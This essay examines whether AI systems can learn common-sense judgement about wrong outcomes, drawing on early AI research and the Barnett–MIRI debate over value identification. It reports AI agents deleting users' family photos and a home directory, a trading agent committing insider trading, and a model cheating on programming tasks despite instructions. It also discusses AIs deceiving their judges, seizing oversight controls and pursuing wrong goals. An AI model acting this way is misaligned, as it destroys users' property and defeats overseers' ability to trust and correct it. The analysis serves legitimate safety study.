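# Whether AI systems can acquire common-sense judgement about when outcomes are wrong

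## What it means to judge that an outcome is wrong

Common-sense judgement is the ability to recognise, without a rule for the case, that an outcome is implausible, defeats its own purpose, or is harmful or wrong. People use it all day, mostly without noticing. A cook who reads "one cup of salt" in a cake recipe suspects a misprint without needing a rule about salt. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to give computer programs the same ability since the late 1950s. The ability now matters in practice because companies sell programs that work on a customer's files, accounts and messages with little supervision. Researchers still disagree about whether such programs can acquire it.

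Suppose a family's computer is nearly full, and the mother asks an AI assistant to free some disk space. The assistant finds that the largest folder contains 90 gigabytes of photographs, deletes it, and reports that the disk now has plenty of room. The folder held the only copy of fifteen years of pictures. The assistant did what she literally asked. She had not told it to spare the photographs, but she would not have thought to tell a human helper either.

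### Three verdicts on one outcome

Almost anyone would call this outcome wrong, but they could mean different things by it.

Someone who judges that an outcome is wrong could mean that it is implausible. Families do not delete their only photos to free up disk space, so anyone who hears that one did will suspect a mistake. This judgement depends on expectations rather than values, so it can apply even to a welcome outcome, such as a lottery win.

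They could also mean that the outcome defeats the purpose of the request. People clear a disk to make room for things they want to keep, and the photographs were among those things. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave a medical example of the same failure in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). MYCIN was an early program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. If a user told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead long before the course ended. MYCIN's designers had given it ways to represent bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death, so it could not take the patient's likely death into account.

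Or they could mean that the outcome is harmful or morally wrong. The children in the pictures have lost something irreplaceable, and nobody asked them. An outcome can be wrong in this sense without being wrong in the other two. Suppose a husband in a bitter divorce asks the assistant to delete the only copies so that his wife will never have them. That is sadly plausible, and deletion would serve his purpose, but it would still be morally wrong. Conversely, an assistant asked to free up space might delete temporary files that the computer rebuilds overnight, which would defeat the purpose of the request but wrong no one. A program could therefore be good at one of these judgements and poor at another, and a test of whether it can judge plausibility would not show whether it can judge morality.

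Bauer (2024), in *AI with Common Sense*, distinguishes eight concepts called "common sense". They include a stock of knowledge that everyone can reason from, a judgement call that falls between intuition and formal reasoning, and a community's shared moral sense. Bauer associates most AI research with the first of these, and recommends asking anyone who makes a claim about AI with common sense which concept they mean.

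### Knowledge, recognition and action

To avoid deleting the photographs, the assistant needs three abilities. It must know that deletion without a backup is permanent, that nobody can photograph a child's third birthday again, and that parents treasure such pictures. It must recognise, without being prompted, that this knowledge applies to the folder it is about to delete. And it must act on that recognition by stopping or asking. People also fail at each of these. A new employee may not know that a file matters, a tired one may know but not think of it, and an anxious one may realise it and delete the file anyway because the boss wants the job done quickly.

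McCarthy's abstract *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983) summarizes this by saying that someone who uses common sense combines general knowledge with the details of the case at hand and chooses an action on that basis. In *What Is Common Sense?*, McCarthy conceded that no firm line separates knowledge from reasoning, because one programmer can build in as a method what another states as a fact. The line between knowledge and recognition is unclear for the same reason. Action is easier to distinguish, since anyone can check whether the folder is gone.

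Nobody can tell from the missing folder which ability failed. In February 2026 a developer, Nick Davidov, reported a loss much like the family's. He said he had asked Claude Cowork, a product of the AI company Anthropic, to organise his wife's desktop, and that it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* treats the event as an allegation, and adds that Apple's support staff later helped Davidov recover the files. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, quotes a message in which Claude said afterwards that its script had run a delete command on what it took for a separate, empty folder. If that is right, the program had the facts wrong and never weighed the photographs against the tidy desktop. But a model's own explanation of a mistake is weak evidence of the cause.

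Some accidents may have little to do with judgement. Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, reported that an assistant deleted 700 gigabytes from the computer of a developer who wanted to remove clutter that was wasting space. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* points to a "variable collision", which usually means that two parts of a program used the same name for two things. Better knowledge of what people value would not have prevented the deletion, but a habit of checking before an irreversible step might have.

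Much of the disagreement about AI and common sense is over which ability is in doubt, so evidence that addresses one doubt may not address another. Researchers who think that common sense comes with learning from human data expect a model to gain knowledge and learn to recognize wrong outcomes together, since people write about both. Others accept that a model can do both but doubt that it will act accordingly. It may correctly judge a deletion wrong and carry it out anyway, which is the judgement-action gap. Still others think that common sense needs explicit knowledge or a model of the world, a view behind hand-built stores of facts such as Cyc. They doubt that a model that learned to recognize wrong outcomes from text will do so reliably in unfamiliar cases. Some critics question the standard for judging common sense, because people disagree about what is sensible.

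### What the early definition covered

McCarthy (1959) gave the field its first definition in *Programs with Common Sense*, under which a program has common sense if it "automatically deduces for itself a sufficiently wide ..." of what it is told and what it already knows. "Automatically" means that nobody has to prompt each deduction. "Immediate" limits the requirement to short steps that any adult takes without effort, so a program need not prove hard theorems. McCarthy did not specify how wide a class is sufficient.

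McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker, which would meet the definition by manipulating sentences in a formal language. Users would improve it mainly by telling it facts about its situation and what they wanted, much as they would instruct a person, instead of rewriting its procedures. If an owner told it "this folder contains the only copy", it would work out that deleting the folder destroys the pictures.

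McCarthy's definition does not distinguish good consequences from bad ones, so a program could satisfy it, deduce that the pictures will be gone, and proceed. The owner would also have to tell it that she wants to keep them. The advice taker is designed to carry out any command it deduces, so McCarthy did not need to ask whether its conclusions would control its actions. In systems that learn from data, that connection is not guaranteed.

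The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked the proposal when McCarthy presented it. In McCarthy's example, the program concluded that a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport should walk to his car. Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, asked whether a taxi might not be cheaper, and why the example left out the time of the flight. His deeper objection was that even a machine with millions of facts in memory must pick out the few that matter now, and he doubted that any program could divide all facts into the relevant and the irrelevant for any given problem. McCarthy replied that practical problems would need a more complex model, but that the conceptual difficulties already arose in the small one, and solving them there would make the rest easy. Bar-Hillel's objection rests on the difference between knowing a fact and recognizing when it matters. A system handling a request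 about disk space, for example, would have to recognize for itself whether a birthday was relevant, because the request would not mention it.

More than half a century later, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus described what a program would have to know. They began with questions that seem silly, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, and whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Answering them takes knowledge of physical objects and materials. Other inferences depend on time. Someone who learns that Mozart was born before Beethoven and died younger can conclude that Mozart died first. Others depend on what people want and believe, as when viewers of *The Godfather* see the severed horse's head and understand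 at once that one man is threatening another.

Davis and Marcus also give an example similar to the photographs. A guest asks a robot waiter for wine, and the robot picks up a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom. To see why it should not pour the wine, the robot must foresee what would happen if it did and know how the guest would feel about it. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, part of the 1984 lecture on MYCIN, McCarthy had already written that the most salient common-sense knowledge concerns how situations change as a result of events, above all the program's own actions.

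### Why a list of rules cannot cover every case

A rule against deleting family photographs would have saved these, but it wouldn't protect a scanned will, a half-finished thesis, or the only recording of a grandfather's voice. Each of those would need another rule. The rules would also need exceptions for duplicates, blurred shots, and pictures that the owner has just asked the assistant to remove.

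In *Circumscription*, McCarthy called a version of this the qualification problem. To state fully when a person can cross a river by rowboat, one must specify that the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken, and compatible with each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. People assume they can use the boat unless something prevents it, rather than working through such a list. Logicians study this as default reasoning.

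Davis and Marcus add two further reasons. One is the "long tail". In many domains, a few cases are very common and a vast number of others are each very rare. They conjecture that common sense follows this pattern throughout. Hardly any text mentions that one should not serve wine in a glass with a cockroach in it, and a robot will hardly ever need to know it, but rare cases are so numerous that together they make up a significant share of what a program encounters.

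The other reason is that nobody knows how general a rule should be. A rule about pins and carrots is too narrow to be useful, but a rule about pushing sharp things into other things has to account for nails in wood, a finger through a knitted mitten, and a pin in water, where the hole fills at once. For the photographs, a rule like "never delete anything irreplaceable" is broad enough, but the assistant would have to decide what is irreplaceable, which takes the judgement the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

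Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to identify, and make a model harder to manipulate into behaving badly. Anthropic still generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, because rules often don't cover the situation that arises. A rule to ask before every permanent deletion would have saved the photographs without any judgement on the assistant's part. But the assistant would also have had to ask about every temporary file, and most users soon start clicking "yes" without reading when they are asked that often.

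### How language models learn, act and take tests

The systems now in dispute are mostly language models, which work very differently from the advice taker. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units, that developers train to predict text. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight. When the network makes a mistake on an example, the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve the next attempt. Developers don't write facts about photographs or rules about deletion into the model.

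The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Given the words "she cried because she had lost her only", a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and training raises the probability of the one the writer used. If the model learns that people grieve for lost pictures, it does so because this helps it predict what people write.

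Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, and they use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs. The score, called a reward, is high for outputs the developers want and low for others, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores reflect people's preferences, typically their choices between two answers. For mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer instead. A reward is always a proxy for what somebody wants. For example, if a developer rewarded the assistant only for the amount of storage it freed, it would get a high score for deleting the photographs.

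An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as editing files or sending messages. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, until the task is done. An agent with permission to delete files may delete the wrong ones without anyone checking first, whereas MYCIN gave its advice to a doctor, who could reject bad advice before it affected the patient.

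Researchers can study a model without letting it act. One way is to read the probabilities that it assigns to different texts. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(answer) = P(word 1) × P(word 2) × … × P(word n)

Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers take the logarithm, called the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. An answer of three words with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.02 and a natural log-probability of about −3.9. A rival answer with a probability of 0.6 has a log-probability of about −0.5, which is higher, so it counts as the model's choice. Longer answers tend to score lower because they have more words, so researchers often correct for length. Log-probability comes closest to the verdict that an outcome is implausible. On its own, it is a poor guide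 to whether an outcome is morally wrong, because people often write about terrible events and a sentence that describes one can be very probable.

The other common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Davis and Marcus complained in 2015 that research on common sense had essentially no benchmarks. An item might describe the nearly full disk and the folder of photographs, ask whether the assistant should delete the folder, and count "no" as correct. Unlike the mother's request, this question draws attention to the folder.

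## The view that AI learns common sense from human data

Some researchers think AI systems don't need common-sense judgement built in, because a system that learns from enough human writing will pick it up. Most of their evidence comes from language models. The idea that a capable machine would have common sense is older, and it gained influence as a reply to stories about machines that follow orders too literally.

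### Too confused to be dangerous

In a 2012 magazine article, Gary Marcus imagined an all-powerful computer that is ordered to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a similar story about a machine that rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars.

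The AI researcher Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, called such stories incoherent. The machine in them must understand people and engineering so well that nobody can stop it, yet it must also believe that kindness could mean forcing people into something they violently resist. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, and Loosemore saw no reason to call a computer superintelligent for proposing it. Elsewhere, Loosemore argued that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would also misunderstand most other subtle things, including how to aim a weapon at its enemies, so it would never have become powerful.

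Loosemore also explained why such a machine should catch its own mistake. It would know that many of its concepts have fuzzy edges, that its probabilities can be wrong, and that it often has to cut a search short, so it would know that its reasoning sometimes reaches silly conclusions. When its programmers protest about the drip, that is good evidence that it has just reached one. The machine in the stories ignores them, which makes sense only if it treats its conclusions as beyond question. In the longer version of the paper, Loosemore remarked that real AI developers put sanity checks into their systems all the time.

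Loosemore thought the stories relied on an outdated picture of AI, in which a logical engine maximises a number that its programmers have defined, so one bad definition ruins everything it does. Loosemore preferred a design in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. In that design, the dopamine plan would conflict with thousands of things the system had learned about people, and no single definition could override them all. Loosemore cited the seven billion people then alive as working examples. Language models are closer to this design than to the logical engine, since their knowledge is spread over a vast number of connections. But their developers also train them to raise a single number, the reward, so the worry about a bad definition still applies.

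Even if Loosemore was right, his argument covers only machines that nobody can stop. An assistant with permission to delete files can destroy fifteen years of photographs while understanding very little. His argument also assumes a machine that understood what people meant would act on it, which Rob Bensinger of MIRI denied.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Loosemore had no working system to cite, but in 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI progress, could cite GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released that March. Barnett addressed the argument to MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues Bensinger and Nate Soares.

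Yudkowsky had written about a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building. A literal-minded genie might grant it by throwing her out. The wisher wants her alive, of course, but also unburned, and anyone who tries to write out the whole wish soon finds that it has no obvious end. It is the same difficulty that defeats a list of rules for protecting files. Barnett's argument was that GPT-4 had made much of this writing-out unnecessary:

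1. MIRI's researchers held that value identification would be hard. Value identification is the problem of obtaining a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad ones.
2. GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person.
3. It did so legibly, meaning that anyone could describe an outcome to it and read its verdict.
4. Developers would therefore soon be able to query a model about any outcome and use the answer as a value function, a function that scores outcomes by how good people would judge them to be.

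Barnett concluded that value identification was easier than MIRI had suggested, and that its researchers should become more optimistic about making AI safe.

The third premise matters because an AI could understand human values perfectly and still be useless as a value function, since it might lie or say nothing when asked. The second premise sets the standard at ordinary human judgement, which some readers will think too low for a very powerful system. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky's own example required no more than this. The genie only had to know what the wisher would have said about each outcome, and an ordinary human brain already contains that knowledge.

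Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or had completely solved value identification, and did not accuse MIRI of expecting a superintelligent machine to misunderstand people. Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares still rejected the first premise as a misreading, and said that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about human values. The dispute is partly about who wrote what before 2017, and the proposal in the fourth premise can be sound whoever is right.

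Barnett's evidence for the second premise came mostly from everyday use. GPT-4 generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what people meant when they gave it instructions. That was striking in 2023, but it was not a measurement, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared models with individual people on the same scenarios, using their average error in predicting how acceptable a behaviour is. The models did better than nearly all the individuals, so "about as well as an average person" now looks too modest for everyday norms. But predicting how people will rate a behaviour is easier than foreseeing what a plan will do to somebody's files.

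### The disk-space request as a query

Suppose the family's assistant used Barnett's proposal. Before acting, it would draw up some plans, describe the outcome of each, and ask a language model how the family would rate that outcome from 0 to 100. It would then carry out the plan with the highest V(o(p)), where o(p) is the outcome of plan p and V is the model's score. The scores below are invented.

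| Plan | Outcome described to the model | Space freed | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the largest folder | The only copy of fifteen years of family photographs is gone | 90 GB | 2 |
| Delete temporary files | Nothing the family uses is gone, but the computer will rebuild the files overnight | 6 GB | 35 |
| Ask before moving the photographs to an external drive | The mother has a question to answer, and all the pictures are safe | 90 GB if she agrees | 90 |

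An assistant that cared only about free space would choose the first plan. With the query, it chooses the third, even though nobody has written a rule about photographs. The low score for the temporary files shows that the model can take into account the purpose of the request as well as the harm.

The result depends heavily on the middle column. If the assistant had described the first outcome as "a large folder is gone and the disk has plenty of room", the model might well have given it 95. Something has to recognise that these are the only copies and include that in the description, and the query alone does not do this. A model could check whether the folder has a backup, but then it would be identifying what matters as well as judging the outcome. In Nick Davidov's case, if Claude's explanation was correct, the script treated the folder as empty. An honest description based on that mistake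 would have been "an empty folder is gone", and any sensible judge would have approved.

The proposal also gets riskier as the assistant considers more plans. Yudkowsky described the problem years earlier, using the example of a neural network that learns to recognise smiling human faces. If a superintelligent AI used the network as its measure of happiness, it might cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, which the network might count as smiles because it had never seen them in training. Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, objected that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a person, and Loosemore agreed. But an AI that knew the difference could still get a high score from the network by making smiley faces.

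The same thing could happen on a family computer. One plan might shrink every photograph to the size of a postage stamp, and the description of its outcome might read "all the photographs are still there, and 88 gigabytes are free". An assistant that compares three ordinary plans will probably never come across a plan like this, but one that searches a million plans for the highest score quite likely will, because a high score can come from the model's mistakes as well as from a good plan. A language model has learned far more about people than a smile detector has, so such mistakes should be rarer. However, Barnett's evidence concerned ordinary questions and does not show how rare they would be under that kind of search.

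### What human writing records

On this view, predicting text could teach a model common-sense judgement about when outcomes are wrong because people express such judgements in what they write. For example, a man who has wiped the wrong drive writes to an internet forum that he thought it held old backups and wishes he had looked first. His sister replies that he should have asked her, since half the pictures were hers, and a stranger tells him to stop using the drive at once and try recovery software.

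A model that predicts this thread well has to learn what people expect a drive to contain and what they regret losing. It has to predict that the sister will blame her brother for not asking, and that she would hardly have complained if he had deleted a folder of installers. The stranger's advice shows which mistakes people can repair. Together these cover all the judgements someone might make about the missing photographs: that the loss was unlikely, that it defeated the purpose of the clean-up, and that it wronged somebody. Nobody wrote the thread to teach a machine about values, and the internet has a great many like it.

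*Against Doom and Pause AI*, by the blogger segyges, quotes an essay's general argument that values are fairly simple to compute and people love to discuss them, so a system that learns to model the world from text learns them with almost no extra effort. The abundance of data is hard to dispute, but the simplicity of values is a conjecture. That conjecture fits poorly with Yudkowsky's example of a wish whose list of conditions never ends, unless most of that list follows from a few things people care about.

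Training AI on human data was not always the obvious route. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), prominent AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. The dominant method then was trial and error in simulated environments. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, but no amount of Go would teach a program that people treasure photographs. An earlier post, *Alignment By Default*, asked whether a powerful system might learn human values simply by modelling its data, and whether AI might turn out safe as a result. The post called this plausible and put the chance at about 10%.

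Human writing also records spite, fraud and bad advice, and a good predictor learns those too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pre-training, according to Transformer. These presumably include the motives of the husband who wants the photographs gone. Pre-training can teach a model how both he and his wife would judge the deletion, but developers rely on post-training to settle whose judgement the model will use.

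### The view since GPT-4

Recent claims for this view have become stronger. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher who left the field because he saw "no point" in more speculative work of this kind, told Transformer that training on human data produces something that "understands human values fairly innately now". In his November 2025 essay, *Alignment will happen by default*, he argued that models learn good and bad in pre-training and that further training quickly moves them towards the good.

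In one test, a trading agent built on ChatGPT traded illegally on a tip about a merger while under pressure from its managers. Garriga-Alonso stresses a related result, that the rate of such misconduct fell to nearly zero when the instructions strongly discouraged it. He takes this to mean that the model was trying to do what its managers wanted, which may be right. But the researchers had supplied a rule for the case, so the result is weak evidence of common-sense judgement.

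In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that "you do get what you train for", and they extend this to what an AI will care about, which Barnett had left open in 2023. They compare training a model to raising a child. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will predictably come to condemn it too. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company that they say critics accuse of endangering the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

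Yudkowsky and Soares had cited various kinds of AI misbehaviour as signs of alien motives, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so the failures look human. This is partly fair, but people have done almost everything at some time, so a theory that predicts "human" behaviour is nearly as hard to refute as the theory Barnett and colleagues call unfalsifiable. They accept that flattery and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted, are real risks. Both can arise when developers reward the wrong thing and the model learns to do exactly what they rewarded.

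Anthropic relies on this view but does not fully trust it. In its constitution for Claude, the company says it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because human text plays such a large part in its training. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic adds that to use good judgement in new situations, models need to understand why it wants certain behaviour. Such an explanation can work only if the model already grasps the concepts in it. But Anthropic warns in the constitution that training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values without the model knowing. It therefore keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, as a backstop in case its other efforts fail.

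### Findings that would count against it

If an AI recognised a deletion as wrong and carried it out anyway, that would count against the bolder claims of 2025, though it would not refute Barnett's 2023 argument, which was about what an AI judges to be wrong. A comment on Garriga-Alonso's essay *Alignment will happen by default* gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5. The model cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even though it had been instructed to say if a task was infeasible. The essay itself notes that models asked whether they are cheating will say yes, and that it is bad. If so, the model could recognise that its cheating was bad and still cheated.

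Barnett's argument would be seriously weakened if models judged familiar cases well but new ones poorly, as critics said of Delphi, an earlier program built to give moral verdicts. It would also be weakened if rewording a description without changing the facts changed a model's verdict, or if models regularly missed a decisive fact that nobody had pointed out to them. A value function with any of these faults might still help check an assistant's plans, but it would not match an average person.

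*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports a finding unfavourable to this view. It compares models' estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who judged 15 everyday behaviours in each of 10 situations. The models underestimated how much societies differ and were partly wrong about which ones find a given behaviour more acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that testing in English may make the models look worse than they are. Even so, a model that predicts American norms better than most Americans could misjudge what a family elsewhere would mind, and a developer who tested it only on American norms would not discover the problem.

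## The view that an AI can know an outcome is wrong and still pursue it

Even if language models had none of these faults and judged every outcome as a sensible person would, researchers at MIRI would still worry, because an AI can judge an outcome correctly without basing its actions on that judgement. A con man may understand his victim's feelings better than her friends do and use that understanding to rob her. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues made versions of this argument long before ChatGPT. Their critics think it applies better to the machines people imagined then than to the ones companies have since built.

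### The burning building

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay from 2007, imagines that your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and that you use a wheelchair and cannot go in after her. You do have an Outcome Pump, a device that makes chosen outcomes more likely. It contains a tiny time machine that can reset time after an outcome, with a probability that you set. You only ever experience a history without a reset, so the device changes the odds like this:

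new probability ∝ old probability × (1 − reset probability)

If you set the reset probability at 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin will land tails 99 times out of 100.

The pump does not understand English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and make the reset probability fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the building. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, and any history in which the user presses it is almost certain to reset. The button is an unreliable safeguard because the pump can also avoid a reset by preventing you from reaching it, and in the story a burning beam falls on you before you can press it.

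You could forbid explosions, but then your mother might fall from a window and break her neck. "Get my mother out of the building" sounds like a safe request because no human rescuer would consider either plan. Yudkowsky says people don't forbid the plans they would hate most because those plans don't occur to them. Getting her out alive and unburned isn't enough. You would also want her not to be terrified and the dog to live, though you would give up the dog to save her. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A brain is finite, so some finite description would cover all its judgements, but Yudkowsky expects it to be long.

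Some readers later treated the essay as a failed prediction, because a language model can easily tell that you want your mother alive. In a preface added in May 2024, Yudkowsky called this a misrepresentation. The Outcome Pump is not an AI, and the essay is about the complexity of what an AI would have to want, not about what it could understand.

In a longer comment, Yudkowsky illustrated the point with a made-up figure of 13,333 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The real number could be anything from a hundred to a billion. An AI needs this information in its beliefs to predict people, but to reliably do what they want, it needs the information in its preferences, meaning whatever it uses to choose between plans. Yudkowsky allowed that putting it there might be as easy as having people type in 13,333 answers, because the essay was only about how much information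 the preferences had to contain. Read this way, the essay gives little reason to expect trouble from AI unless one also argues that an AI's preferences will not simply follow from what it knows.

### An accurate map and a different goal

Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued for this view in 2013, in a reply to Loosemore, under the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. In this sense, a system cares about something if that thing affects which plan it picks, whether or not it has feelings.

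Bensinger agreed with Loosemore that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what its makers meant, perhaps better than they did. But he argued that it would still choose plans according to the goal its programmers gave it at the start. Learning more about people would improve its understanding of human values, but would not by itself replace that goal.

In this thought experiment, an AI replaces the Outcome Pump and has the same goal of maximising distance. For each plan, it predicts the distance and how you would rate the outcome from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented.

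| Plan | Predicted distance, D | Predicted rating, W |
|---|---|---|
| A firefighter carries her down the stairs | 40 metres | 98 |
| She falls from a window | 6 metres | 3 |
| The gas main explodes | 150 metres | 0 |

The AI picks the explosion because that plan has the highest D. It has made no mistake about W, and a better estimate of W would not change its choice. A better estimate could even make matters worse, because if you could switch the AI off, it could use your predicted rating to work out which plans to hide from you.

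People who learn that natural selection favoured sexual pleasure because it led to children do not usually stop using contraception. MIRI's researchers used this example to show that a mind can understand what its "designer" wanted without changing its behaviour.

An obvious remedy is to make W the goal by telling the AI to do what people mean. Bensinger replied that the programmers write a first version, which then improves itself until it is far cleverer than they are. The finished system could tell them exactly how to write the first version, but they need that advice before the finished system exists.

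Programmers could try an instruction such as "once you understand what is good, make that your goal". The first version of the system would need a test for what counts as good, which the programmers would have to write. If the test were slightly wrong, the system would adopt the wrong goal. It might later discover the error and see that its makers would be horrified, but it would have no reason to fix it, because nothing would have gone wrong by the standard of its own goal.

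### Whether understanding was ever the hard part

In 2023, Barnett proposed using GPT-4's verdicts to tell good outcomes from bad. Yudkowsky thought this argument missed the distinction between knowing that an outcome is wrong and not pursuing it. He replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but isn't held back by bad ones.

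Barnett answered that MIRI had described two difficulties, specifying what people want and getting an AI to pursue it, and that GPT-4 was evidence about the first. He cited a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic, and the first problem he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. A year earlier, Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

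Barnett is right that MIRI described specification as hard, but Soares had a stricter standard in mind. He said the difficulty had always been finding something that stays good when an extremely powerful system pursues it as hard as it can, not recognising that you should call for help when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He doubted that ordinary people could directly find such a thing either. GPT-4's sensible answers to everyday questions meet Barnett's standard but are little evidence about whether it meets Soares's.

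The two sides also read Bensinger's essay differently. MIRI's defenders cite its slogan to make the general point that understanding human values is different from caring about them. Barnett took the essay to be about an AI that cares too much about its given goal, following it to the letter and ignoring only what the programmers meant by it. The essay mostly supports Barnett's reading, since Bensinger blames a goal written by people who did not fully understand human values. If that is the danger, a better specification would remove part of it. But someone would still have to make that specification the AI's goal, and Bensinger's point about the order of events applies to that step too.

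Barnett thought a language model would make this step easier as well, because an AI would only need to care about the verdict of a particular function rather than everything in human morality. Someone on MIRI's side objected that "ring a random number and ask whoever answers what is good" is also a short instruction, and nobody expects it to make a superintelligence safe. Another participant replied that a language model could be a far better adviser than a stranger, because it could follow the AI's reasoning and keep up with it.

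Yudkowsky objected that the function that judges outcomes has to exist somewhere in the physical world. If the verdict comes from a person pressing a button, an AI that wants the button pressed could drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett expected human supervisors to stay in control, because checking a plan tends to be easier than inventing one and other software can help them check. This part of the dispute matters most for current systems. Whoever is right about what MIRI wrote in 2007, experiments can test whether an AI deceives its judges.

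### What depends on a hand-written goal

Bensinger wrote as if programmers would code a goal before the system understood anything. Developers do not build language models that way, which somewhat weakens the argument.

The order of events is now more favourable than on the older view, in which a machine would understand people only once it was too powerful to correct. Yudkowsky admitted that MIRI had not expected GPT-4. One reply to him pointed out that understanding had arrived before lethal capability, so developers can now aim their training at that understanding. A finished system still cannot advise on its own first version, but developers can use a current model to help train its successor.

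The literal-minded genie is also a poor description of current models, which, as Barnett stressed, largely do what people intend. If you asked one for a plan to rescue your mother, it would be very unlikely to suggest blowing up the gas main. So something like W does affect the model's behaviour in ordinary cases.

Bensinger later made an argument that applies even if nobody writes the AI's goal by hand. An AI with false beliefs will make bad predictions, and observation will show that they are wrong. An AI with the wrong goal can be just as good at chemistry or economics as one with the right goal, so its successes and failures in those fields do not correct the goal. A critic replied that developers can correct the goal themselves by penalising bad conduct in training as reliably as they penalise bad predictions.

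Training can correct bad conduct that developers can see. But suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, and it aims to calculate digits of pi but believes that making diamonds is the best way to do so. It will make diamonds, so training will have nothing to penalise. The example shows that an AI can behave well while having a bad goal, but not that training is likely to produce such a goal.

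The complexity of human values does not settle whether an AI would pursue an outcome it knows is wrong. One participant in the debate pointed out that if an AI's goal were drawn at random, simple values would be almost as unlikely to come up as complex ones. Even a goal that could be specified in 100 bits would come up about once in 10³⁰ draws. But training is not a random draw, and it has produced models whose verdicts on the burning building example match most people's. It is still uncertain whether training shapes a model's goals as well as it shapes the answers developers can check.

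### The argument since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they accept that people would not have to list every human desire, because an AI could in principle be motivated to do what we mean. They call this a "pipe dream" for today's systems, because developers grow them by training rather than design them piece by piece.

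They also warn against reading too much into good behaviour. A model that acts kindly 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% kind, because a much more powerful AI would have options that never came up in training. Even an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or hold everyone to the values of the 2020s forever. Its other preferences could also distort this one. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that liked having humans around might still want to change them.

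In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) state MIRI's conclusion more flatly, writing that superintelligent AI is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". The supplement's examples show many ways to go wrong, but the number of ways is weak evidence of how often training leads to them. Most possible strings of words are gibberish, for example, yet language models rarely write it. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that developers notice gibberish at once, but nobody can tell what a model's goals are from its output.

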